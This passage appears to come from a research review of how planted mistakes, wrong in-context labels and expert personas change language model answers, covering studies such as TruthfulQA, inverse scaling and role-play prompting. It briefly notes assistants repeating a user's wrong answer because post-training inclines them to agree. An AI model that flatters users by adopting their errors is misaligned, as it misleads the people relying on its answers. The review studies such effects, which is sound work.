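Nam and colleagues recorded which wrong answers the models gave, which allows a partial test of the two explanations. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, they picked the planted answer at random from the three wrong options. If the planted answer did not influence which wrong option a model chose, one-third of the model's wrong answers would match it by chance, even if the model favoured some options over others. A model that had only inferred an incompetent author would choose wrong options more often, but should not favour the planted one.

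The measured shares were all above one-third. Across seven open models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched the planted one after two repetitions, and 75% to 99% did after ten.

Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on the same benchmark for three of these models. Combining accuracy with the matching shares gives a rough breakdown of all the answers, including the wrong ones that the model can't have copied. The rows without planted mistakes show the one-third of wrong answers that would match by chance.

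| Model | Planted mistakes | Correct | Wrong, same as planted | Wrong, another option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| | 2 | 21% | 46% | 33% |
| | 5 | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 14% | 29% | 58% |
| | 2 | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| | 5 | 3% | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| | 2 | 22% | 68% | 11% |
| | 5 | 15% | 77% | 8% |

Repetitions of the planted answer account for the whole increase in errors. Other wrong answers became rarer in all three models, partly because an answer that copies the planted option can't also be a different mistake. A fairer measure is the share of correct answers among those that didn't match the planted one. For Qwen2.5-3B this share hardly changed (38%, 39% and 37%), and for Qwen3-4B it rose from 51% to about two-thirds. For Gemma-2-2B it fell from 19% to 13% and then rose to 33%, but that model's normal score is below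 the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its responses may not have contained a valid choice. A model may also copy more often on hard questions, which would leave easier questions in the comparison and hide a loss of skill. With those reservations, the results clearly show copying but no consistent sign of any other effect.

Other results from Nam and colleagues also favour copying. They showed the models correct but unusual solutions to five programming problems. In one, the program had to decide whether a single swap could put three letters in order, and the supplied solution just listed the answer for all six arrangements. Claude never used the supplied approaches on its own. After five showings, it used them in at least 43 of 50 attempts on each of four problems and in 20 of 50 on the fifth. GPT-4.1 and Gemini adopted them much less consistently. On disputed policy claims, where skill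 hardly matters, the models took the side they normally rejected in under 5% of answers, but in 28% once that side appeared as their own earlier reply.

Correct answers persist in the same way. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a short note naming the right answer corrected 80.2% of a model's wrong answers when no earlier turn preceded it, but only 23.3% when the conversation included the model's own reasoning. A note naming a wrong option overturned 27.6% of the model's right answers when there was no earlier turn, and 1.9% when its reasoning was included.

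The model may still be inferring something about the author. A person who has answered C five times will probably answer C again, so an ideal predictor of that person would repeat the answer too. Both accounts predict repetition when the question stays the same, so repetition alone can't distinguish them. When a user suggests a wrong answer, the assistant may also repeat it because post-training can make assistants inclined to agree with people.

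To rule out copying, researchers have to plant errors in the answers to different questions from the ones they score. The scored question should not depend on the earlier answers, as each total in the running sum depends on the one before it. If the questions share a set of answer letters, researchers should shuffle the options, because a model might otherwise repeat "C". A control conversation with correct answers to the same earlier questions would keep length and subject equal. The Codex experiment, which used buggy solutions to unrelated problems, came closer to this design than most later work on conversations.

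### Training on planted errors

Since a model can often answer correctly in a fresh conversation, developers might be able to train it to do so in one that contains mistakes. Nam and colleagues trained three small open models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, both with and without planted mistakes in the training prompts. Averaged over models and benchmarks, training with planted mistakes gave 43% higher accuracy than training without them when the test conversation contained errors presented as the model's own, and 60% higher when it contained a user's error. The corresponding gains were 34% and 35% with preference training, in which the model learns to favour a correct response over an incorrect one.

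The improvement varied by benchmark and model. On ToMBench, which tests understanding of what story characters believe or want, three planted mistakes lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 53.5% to 40.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 48.5%, and training with planted mistakes raised it to 69.0%, above the untrained model's score without mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of difficult exam questions, three mistakes lowered the same model's score from 45.1% to 16.9%, and it was still 16.9% after training with planted mistakes. Qwen3-4B's average score on the science and exam questions did not improve.

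The training also helped little with repeated attempts, where the models saw their own earlier mistakes. On GPQA Diamond with three attempts, training with planted mistakes beat ordinary reinforcement learning by one percentage point for each Qwen model and by eight for Gemma-2-2B. Qwen3-4B scored 54.0% after training with planted mistakes, the same as with no extra training. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, the gains ranged from zero to two points.

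Nam and colleagues explain that learning to disregard a wrong answer restores a model's existing ability but does not help it solve problems it could not solve before. The planted mistakes always concerned the question being asked, so the models may have learned only to distrust an answer already given to that question, which would not protect them from errors on other questions.

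## Whether larger models copy flaws more faithfully

Larger models usually predict text better, which can make their answers worse in two ways. First, they can repeat false claims that are common in the training text. If most people who write about broken mirrors mention seven years of bad luck, a model that has learned this text well will repeat the superstition even when the prompt has no flaws. Second, they may more closely copy flaws in the prompt, such as the buggy functions in the Codex experiment, because they are better at using those flaws to predict what comes next.

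A model's tendency to copy its prompt can conflict with its tendency to repeat what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt misquotes a famous line and asks for an exact copy. A model that follows its context closely will reproduce the mistake, while one that has learned the original line well may correct it. Evidence that larger models repeat more misconceptions is therefore not evidence that they copy more errors from a prompt.

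### Questions that people often answer wrongly

Errors that come from too little learning should become rarer as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made one such error when it gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) contrast such errors with what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely given the training text. Imitative falsehoods should become more common as a model learns that text better. To test this, they wrote 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people answer these questions falsely because of a misconception.

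They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more without trying them on the model. In the main test, each model wrote a full-sentence answer by always choosing its most probable token. This setting can exaggerate how common a misconception is. If a question had only two possible answers and 60% of writers gave the false one, a perfect predictor would give the false one every time.

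Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves. They counted an answer as true if it contained no false claim, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The table shows their results for two families of base models, after a default prompt of unrelated trivia questions. The last column is the share of informative answers that were true, calculated from the other figures.

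| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% | 22% |
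| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% | 28% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |

The largest models gave the fewest true answers, but mainly because small models more often gave uninformative answers, which counted as true. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave informative answers more often, but the share of those answers that were true stayed near one-fifth as model size increased.

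Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice version gives better evidence of an actual decline, because a model can't avoid the question. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to prepared true and false answers. Larger models again did worse. GPT-J scored 12% below the smallest GPT-Neo, and no model clearly beat random guessing.

Lin and colleagues tested whether odd wording made the questions hard. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, while keeping its form. Truthfulness on these control questions rose with model size in every model family. Rephrasing the original questions had little effect on the scores. Both results suggest that the content of the questions caused the failures, as the imitation account predicts.

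For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes each. Their answers were true 94% of the time, and both true and informative 87% of the time. A second person chose between one true and one false reference answer for 100 questions, and disagreed with the official choice on 7% of them.

### Objections to the benchmark

Filtering the questions against the largest GPT-3 put that model at a disadvantage. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score, which can be read as the probability that an answer is true, fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. On the full set of questions, the largest GPT-3 scored lowest, so filtering explains only part of the trend. Scores on the unfiltered questions also fell for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which Lin and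 colleagues did not use for filtering, from 0.384 for the smallest model to 0.287 for the largest.

Counting non-committal answers as true also changes the meaning of the "Professor Smith" result that Andreas recounts. Lin and colleagues report that the truthfulness of the largest GPT-3 rose from 20.4% with the default prompt to 58.1% with the helpful one, a larger increase than in Andreas's account. But the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 63.3%, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The prompt made the model much more cautious, and there is little sign that it drew out more knowledge.

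The multiple-choice version had a different weakness. Its false options were often paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules like this could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with one true and one false option, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Nearly all the models they tested did better on it than on the old version. If models had been exploiting the extra options, they should have found the old version easier, so the shortcut probably hadn't inflated earlier scores much.

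The new version also has surface patterns that help identify the true answers. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used six such features, including length and hedging, identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. This makes high absolute scores hard to interpret, since a model that tends to begin with "No" would gain points. Comparisons between models are safer. With 314 of the 790 pairs removed, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2%, close to chance, but the ranking of 14 open models stayed largely the same.

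### Misconceptions in later models

The trend began to reverse soon after Lin and colleagues published the benchmark. On the multiple-choice version, larger models did better than smaller ones in three newer series: OpenAI's InstructGPT, an Anthropic series, and DeepMind's Gopher. OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its models to behave as if they had read a prompt asking for honesty. Without that training, Anthropic's models still got worse with size. Gopher was a base model, but DeepMind had filtered its training data more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. Changing the training text could therefore help too, as the imitation account predicts.

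The recovery looked slow at the time. A straight-line extrapolation gave an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48%, against 95% for a person, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress. By January 2025, Evans and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-option version, but the comparison is approximate because they had no human score for that version. The highest-scoring models were often the most capable generally.

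Evans and colleagues also found that base models, which have had no post-training, now seem to improve with size. They still scored well below chat models of similar ability, which suggests that post-training adds a good deal of truthfulness. Evans and colleagues were unsure whether the improvement in base models would hold for full-sentence answers or for the new two-option test. This matters because multiple choice is only a rough substitute for written answers. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that multiple-choice scores agree with human judgements less closely than scores from a language model acting as a judge.

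### Prize tasks that involve imitation

*Inverse Scaling* describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. The organisers attributed the poor results on only one winning task, a logic task called Modus Tollens, to models imitating bad patterns in the training text. A typical item says that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The model must say whether it follows that John has no pet. It does, but people often get this form of argument wrong, so the training text may contain the same mistake.

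Small models scored close to 100% on the task and larger ones close to 0%, but this may not mean that the larger models had learned a human fallacy. The correct answer was always "Yes", so small models could have scored well through a general preference for "Yes", and a modest shift toward "No" could have pushed larger models to the other extreme. GPT-4 was nearly perfect both before and after human-feedback training, so even if the fallacy caused the drop, the effect did not persist in that larger base model.

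Another winner, Hindsight Neglect, tests how closely models follow patterns in the context. The prompt contains ten questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. The marked answers are correct, but in every example the good bets happen to win and the bad bets lose. The final question describes a bad bet that wins. Small models guessed, while many larger ones said that the bet was right, apparently because they had picked up the accidental pattern. The prompt contains no mistakes and doesn't imply an incompetent author, so this is evidence that larger models follow patterns more closely, but not that they imitate poor work more closely. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4.

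Resisting Correction suggests the opposite. The prompt asks the model to repeat sentences exactly and gives examples of clean sentences copied word for word. The last sentence contains a small flaw, such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied it, while larger ones more often corrected it despite the instruction. Training to follow instructions made this worse in two series of models. The larger models copied the flaw less faithfully because they had learned normal spelling better. Perhaps the clean examples also implied a careful writer, but the task doesn't test that separately.

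The contest's trends did not reliably hold for still larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, including Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, performance fell as model size increased, then rose again. It rose throughout on one task and kept falling on four. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do an easier, misleading task, while larger ones can ignore it and do the real one, but they did not test this explanation.

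On Modus Tollens and Resisting Correction, performance rose at the largest size, but the largest PaLM still scored close to or below the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks, and an example with step-by-step reasoning brought Modus Tollens to almost 100% at every size. Since the models already had the ability to answer, much of their earlier failure came from how the prompt presented the task.

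### Examples with the wrong labels

Researchers can test the effect of flawed contexts more directly by showing a model examples with wrong labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contained 16 examples from each of two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The researchers swapped a growing share of the labels but scored the model's answers against the true labels.

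Small models' accuracy changed little when labels in the prompt's examples were swapped, and it seldom fell below the 50% expected from guessing, even when every label was wrong. Some large models followed the swapped labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, dropped from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them swapped. The original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, so size alone doesn't explain which models followed the labels.

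The experiment measures how readily a model learns a new rule, which is a useful ability in other settings. The results don't show that models infer an incompetent author. An author who couldn't tell positive reviews from negative ones would label them at random, and a model imitating that author would score about 50%. To score 22.5% on a two-way choice, a model has to identify the right answer in most cases and then give the other one. After 32 examples that all reverse the labels, it is sensible to infer that the words have swapped meanings.

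Post-training made a difference in the clearest comparison, between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which is the same models after training on instructions. With all labels swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below guessing. Flan-PaLM was still better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wei, Lu and colleagues conclude that the training strengthened the use of examples, but strengthened the reliance on a label's normal meaning more. The low score of text-davinci-002 shows that instruction training doesn't always keep accuracy from falling below guessing.

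Other researchers found similar effects. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that swapped labels harmed larger models more than smaller ones, with and without chat training. But smaller models are affected too. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), swapped labels usually reduced accuracy significantly across the models tested, including LLaMA and Falcon, wherever a model could do the task with normal labels.

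### Where false examples take over inside the network

A model shown wrong labels might fail to compute the right answer, or compute it and then replace it. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested which happens by reading predictions partway through the network. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each adding to a running internal state. The researchers applied the model's normal final step to the state after each layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there.

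"Overthinking the Truth" tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets with up to 40 examples in the prompt. In the main condition, the labels were rotated so that every member of a class received the same wrong label. In early layers, predictions were about equally accurate whether the examples were correct or false. Accuracy then diverged sharply at what the paper calls critical layers, which in GPT-J were layers 13 and 14 for all but two of the datasets. From there on, accuracy tended to improve after correct examples and decline after false ones.

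The table compares the full networks with versions in which Halawi and colleagues switched off the late layers. Each figure is the average accuracy, adjusted for a model's overall bias toward particular labels.

| Model | False examples, full network | False examples, late layers off | Correct examples, full network | Correct examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
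| GPT-J, 6 billion | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Switching off the late layers of GPT-J recovered 10 percentage points after false examples and lost less than two after correct ones. The recovery was much smaller in GPT-2 XL and within the margin of error in GPT-NeoX. The gap between correct and false examples did not grow steadily with size either. It was 12 points for GPT-2 XL, 28 for GPT-J and 16 for GPT-NeoX. These figures are a weak test of size because the models come from different families and GPT-2 XL could fit only 20 examples. Across their models, Halawi and colleagues saw no clear effect of size or instruction tuning on the tendency of early layers to outperform the full network.

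In GPT-J, most of the harm came from attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier tokens. Certain late heads attended to the labels of earlier examples in the same class and made the model more likely to repeat them. Halawi and colleagues identified the five strongest of these heads on a toy dataset. Switching them off closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and false examples on the 14 real datasets, with little loss after correct examples. Switching off five random heads barely helped.

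This is good evidence that copying causes a substantial part of the effect. With more false examples, GPT-J increasingly gave the specific wrong label that the prompt had paired with that class. The remaining gap, about 60%, could come from other copying heads or from something closer to an estimate of the author's reliability. Halawi and colleagues suspect that the network represents whether an example is correct only after the critical layers, which would be a step toward such an estimate, but they did not measure this directly.

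Random labels imitate an incompetent author more closely than consistently false labels do, because they give the model no new rule to learn. With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 15 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, about half the drop from consistently false labels. This is consistent with the model inferring that the author is incompetent, but random labels also teach it less about the task and still include wrong answers it can copy.

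### Size, post-training and reasoning in current models

Truthfulness about common misconceptions declined with model size mostly in base models from around 2021. Later base models appear not to show this decline, and post-training has improved truthfulness further. Some related problems lasted longer. In Memo Trap, another prize task, a model has to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and GPT-4 did worse than every version of GPT-3 that the organisers tested. A model that no longer repeats many popular myths can therefore still fail to follow an instruction when it has strongly memorised the usual wording.

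The finding that models are sensitive to flawed context has held up better than the claim that this sensitivity grows with size. Flawed context still impaired the large open models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiments, but neither that result nor the Codex trend shows that larger models are more sensitive than small ones. The label experiments are the best evidence that larger models follow context more closely, but they involve rules that a model can learn from examples, and they predate current reasoning models.

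Training methods now seem to matter at least as much as model size. When Nam and colleagues tested commercial models on geometry problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted planted mistakes far better than GPT-4.1. Researchers can't easily tell how much of that difference comes from size, because the companies don't publish their models' parameter counts.

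## Experiments in which expert personas helped

An expert persona is a prompt that tells a model that it is a skilled person or should write as one. Several studies from 2021 to 2023 reported that such prompts improved a model's output. Some compared the expert persona only with a less suitable persona, so they can't show that it works better than an ordinary prompt. Others compared it with an ordinary prompt, but their expert prompts also made the answers longer or led the model to write out its reasoning.

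### The masterful translator

People first used expert personas with base models. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argue that GPT-3's output reflects all the ways people might continue a prompt. A good prompt therefore has to rule out the continuations the user doesn't want, for example by describing a skilled author.

The experiment tested expert personas on French-to-English translation with two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. None of these prompts included a worked example.

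| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original wording, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| "French:", the phrase, then "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The phrase, then "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:" | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The expert prompt, which described a masterful translator, did far better than OpenAI's wording, but so did the plain one with two labels. The expert prompt scored 3.0 points higher than the plain one on Babbage and 0.4 lower on Curie. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when GPT-3 failed with OpenAI's wording, it often wrote another French sentence or left blanks as if for a student to fill in, instead of producing a bad translation. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from making clear that an English translation should come next. To isolate the effect of describing the translator as skilled, they would have needed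 to test the same sentence without "masterful" and "flawlessly".

They also had GPT-3 choose its own expert, in a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. Asked how humankind should ensure that advanced AI is aligned, GPT-3 chose Elon Musk, then had the narrator say he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The demonstration was not scored, but it suggests that a model may pick the person most often mentioned with a subject rather than the most skilled one.

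### Children, experts and average people

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, tested personas more systematically. Their prompts began with "If you were a" and the persona, and they repeated many of the tests with five paraphrases. They used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, and for some tasks ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). Both models were post-trained, so the personas also served as instructions.

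The first task was a gambling game from psychology. A player chooses between two slot machines ten times and sees the payout after each choice. The player tries to earn as much as possible while learning each machine's average payout. Vicuna played as someone aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20, with 2,000 games for each age and prompt wording. Older personas earned more, but when Salewski and colleagues extended the ages to 60, they found no significant change after 20. Llama 2, a larger open model, also earned more as its persona's age rose from 2 to 20.

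To see how the choices differed, they fitted this model:

P(first machine) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

V is the difference between the machines' estimated payouts, U is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. A high β₁ means the player sticks to the machine that looks better, and a high β₂ means it tries the one it knows less about. As the persona's age rose from 2 to 20, β₁ increased and β₂ decreased. Psychologists have similarly found that children explore more than adults.

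Vicuna answered only "1" or "2" in this game, so the older personas earned more through better choices, not through longer answers, written reasoning or a more expert tone. But every game used a persona, and earnings stopped rising once the persona's age reached 20. The child personas may therefore have made Vicuna play worse than it normally would, rather than any persona improving its play.

To test expertise, Salewski and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For a question in high school computer science, the matching persona was a "high school computer science expert". They compared this persona with experts in other subjects from the same broad field, experts from other fields, and four neutral personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person.

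In all four broad fields, both models scored highest on average when prompted as an expert in the subject being tested, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lower still as an expert from another field. The order was less clear in subjects where the models knew little. Vicuna, for example, did little better than guessing as a high school macroeconomics expert. This is what we would expect if personas only bring out knowledge a model already has.

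The right expert beat the wrong one, but the experiment had no prompt without a persona, so it doesn't show whether the right expert would have beaten that too. The neutral personas are a poor substitute, since "average person" implies modest knowledge. In three of the four subjects that the paper presents as examples, Vicuna did worse as a neutral persona than as any kind of expert, even an unrelated one. ChatGPT did about as well with a neutral persona as with an expert in a related subject, so part of its gap between the right and wrong expert came from the wrong expert lowering its performance.

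Again the models gave only a letter, which rules out answer length and written reasoning as explanations. The persona most likely changed which knowledge the model recalled. An expert's title also names the subject of the question, which might help by itself. When Salewski and colleagues switched to the standard MMLU prompt, which names the subject whatever the persona, accuracy rose but the experts ranked in the same order. So the persona seems to have had some effect beyond identifying the subject. But not all of that effect comes from implied skill, since describing the expert as black, white, male or female lowered both models' accuracy.

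In a third task, each persona described 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car, using about 45 words for each. The researchers removed the names from the descriptions and had CLIP, a model that matches text to images, use them to identify photographs. ChatGPT's descriptions of birds worked about twice as well when it wrote as an ornithologist as when it wrote as a car mechanic, and the reverse held for cars. Age had an even larger effect. Descriptions of cars by a 20-year-old persona gave 54.9% accuracy, against about 4% for a two-year-old persona, which described a Hummer as a car that "goes vroom vroom". ChatGPT can describe a Hummer in more detail, but left that detail out when writing as a two-year-old. The result shows how much a persona can lower the quality of a description, but provides little evidence about whether an expert persona can raise it.

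### Longer answers that a judge prefers

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared expert personas with a prompt that had no persona. GPT-3.5 first writes a description of an ideal expert for the question, guided by three examples, and then answers the question with that description in its prompt. In one case, the control prompt was just "Describe the structure of an atom." The expert prompt put more than 100 words before the same request, beginning "You are a physicist specialized in atomic structure".

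GPT-4 compared expert and plain answers to 500 instructions and rated the expert answer better in 48.5% of cases and the plain one better in 23%. However, the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108 across the full set of 52,000 instructions. The judging prompt listed level of detail as a criterion alongside helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, so longer answers had an advantage even if they were no more correct. Xu and colleagues removed openings such as "As a physicist", so stated titles alone don't explain the result.

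The answers were longer because of the detailed description, not the idea of an expert. When Xu and colleagues used a single line telling GPT-3.5 to imagine being an expert and answer professionally, its answers averaged 109 words, almost the same as without it. The longer description also gave the model things to write about. The description of the imaginary physicist mentioned electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, and the expert answer ended by explaining both, while the plain answer mentioned neither. In effect, GPT-3.5 had drafted an outline before answering, and the same list of topics might have helped even without the persona.

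Xu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy separately. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) measured it on 750 reasoning questions and found an average gain of 1%, which was not statistically significant.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers for six qualities on a five-point scale. A role selected to suit the question raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points, and the average of all six scores hardly changed.

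The expert roles helped slightly when users wanted advice, where a cautious professional manner is useful, and hurt when users wanted a concept explained. Xiao and colleagues wrote the roles to encourage professional terminology, so some of the extra depth came from following a style instruction. A judge that weights depth above clarity would prefer the expert answers even if they were no more accurate.

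### Roles that lead to written reasoning

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong et al., 2023) reports the largest measured gains in accuracy. In the control condition, the researchers gave ChatGPT only the question. In the role-play condition for arithmetic, they first told it "From now on, you are an excellent math teacher", adding that it always taught problems correctly and that the user was its student. They then included a reply in which the model accepted the role, followed by the question. They had sampled several such replies in advance, chosen the one that best fitted the role, and used it for every question.

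In one problem, ChatGPT had to find the difference in height between two boys, one of whom was 4 feet tall and grew 3 inches. Given the question alone, it added 4 and 3 to get 7 inches. When the prompt also assigned it the role, it converted the feet to inches first and reached the right answer.

The table shows accuracy on all 12 datasets. The middle column is for a common prompt that has no persona and adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

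| Dataset | Question alone | Step by step | Role-play | Gain from role-play, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.0% | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 78.2% | 2.2 |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 88.6% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 2.5 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 53.9% | 63.8% | 10.3 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 98.2% | 96.9% | 98.0% | −0.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 75.3% | 76.3% | 83.8% | 8.5 |
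| CSQA (common sense) | 74.5% | 68.8% | 77.2% | 2.7 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 66.0% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 1.0 |
| Last Letter (joining the last letters of words) | 23.8% | 53.2% | 84.2% | 60.4 |
| Coin Flip (tracking a coin) | 55.2% | 98.8% | 89.4% | 34.2 |
| Date Understanding | 67.8% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 2.1 |
| Shuffled Objects (tracking swaps) | 38.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% | 29.0 |

On three of the twelve datasets (Last Letter, Coin Flip and Shuffled Objects), ChatGPT didn't write out its working unless prompted. Role-play raised accuracy on these three by an average of 41 points, compared with 3 points on the other nine. The step-by-step prompt also brought large gains on the three, and it beat role-play on two of them. This pattern supports Kong and colleagues' conclusion that role-play indirectly triggers step-by-step reasoning.

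The roles for two of these datasets weren't experts in the usual sense either. For Coin Flip, ChatGPT's role was a coin that always knows which side is up. For Shuffled Objects, it was a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which is close to asking the model to write out its working.

AQuA and SVAMP need a different explanation, because ChatGPT already wrote out its working there and the step-by-step prompt barely helped. If the maths teacher helped by implying mathematical skill, characters from other professions should have helped much less. Kong and colleagues tried several:

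| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |

The police officer and the farmer did as well as the mathematician, to within one question on AQuA, so most of the benefit didn't depend on skill in mathematics. A general impression of competence may have contributed, since the prompts described a responsible officer and an experienced farmer. The friendly exchange that came before the question in each role may also have contributed. Two roles described as bad at mathematics scored below the question asked without a role, though their prompts came close to asking for mistakes.

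The wording around the role also mattered. On AQuA, telling ChatGPT only that it was a maths teacher gave 57.1% accuracy. Praising the teacher and mentioning the student raised this to 60.2%, and adding the model's reply to the prompt raised it to as much as 63.8%. AQuA has only 254 questions, and Kong and colleagues compared their wordings on it, so the 10-point gain is the best of several attempts.

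The paper used the Last Letter task to check whether a longer prompt alone could explain the gain. Accuracy was 60.8% without the model's reply in the prompt, 69.4% to 75.6% with generic replies of different lengths, and 84.2% with the chosen reply, which was shorter than all the generic ones. The paper attributes the difference to deeper immersion in the role, but the chosen reply, unlike the generic ones, also restated the task.

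Role-play's advantage over the step-by-step prompt shrank when ChatGPT answered each question ten times and the researchers took its most common answer, from 31.0 to 3.4 points on Last Letter and from 9.9 to 3.1 on AQuA. So ChatGPT could often reach the right answer with the step-by-step prompt too, but less reliably in a single attempt. Role-play also helped open models less, adding 7 points on Last Letter for the largest Llama 2 chat model and 3 for Vicuna-33B.

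### Expert roles in newer models

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined expert roles with a request for step-by-step thinking and tested 20 models, including GPT-4.1, on seven benchmarks. They report that the combination beat the better of two ordinary prompts, one with and one without the step-by-step request, in about two-thirds of cases.

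That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Khan and colleagues kept only the best combination of role and position in the prompt for each model and benchmark. Most models had two preset roles and three positions, so six expert prompts were compared with two ordinary ones. If all eight were equally good, an expert prompt would come first 75% of the time by chance.

The biggest differences are too large to be due to chance, but they probably don't reflect a change in skill. Gemma3-12b's score rose from 23% to 67% on AQuA, an algebra test where guessing gives 20%, and fell from 85% to 51% on OpenBookQA, a test of science and common sense. The model could already do algebra, since it solved over 85% of GSM8K problems without a role. The scoring program searched each response for the first letter or number that could be an answer, so a prompt that changes a response's layout can change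 the score even if the model's conclusion is the same.

Changing a single word gives a cleaner comparison. Khan and colleagues took the best prompts for six models on three benchmarks and either deleted "expert" or replaced it with "amateur". Deleting it usually lowered accuracy, but this comparison favours "expert" because they had selected prompts that did well with that word. Comparing the two altered versions avoids this bias, and "amateur" did worse than no label in 17 of 18 cases, typically by only a little over 1%. This is good evidence that a skill label has some effect when the profession stays the same, though the models may have been following the label as an instruction.

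None of the 20 models were reasoning models. Reasoning models write out their working anyway, so a role that helps mainly by getting a model to do this would probably help them less.

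## Experiments in which expert personas did not help, and why results differ

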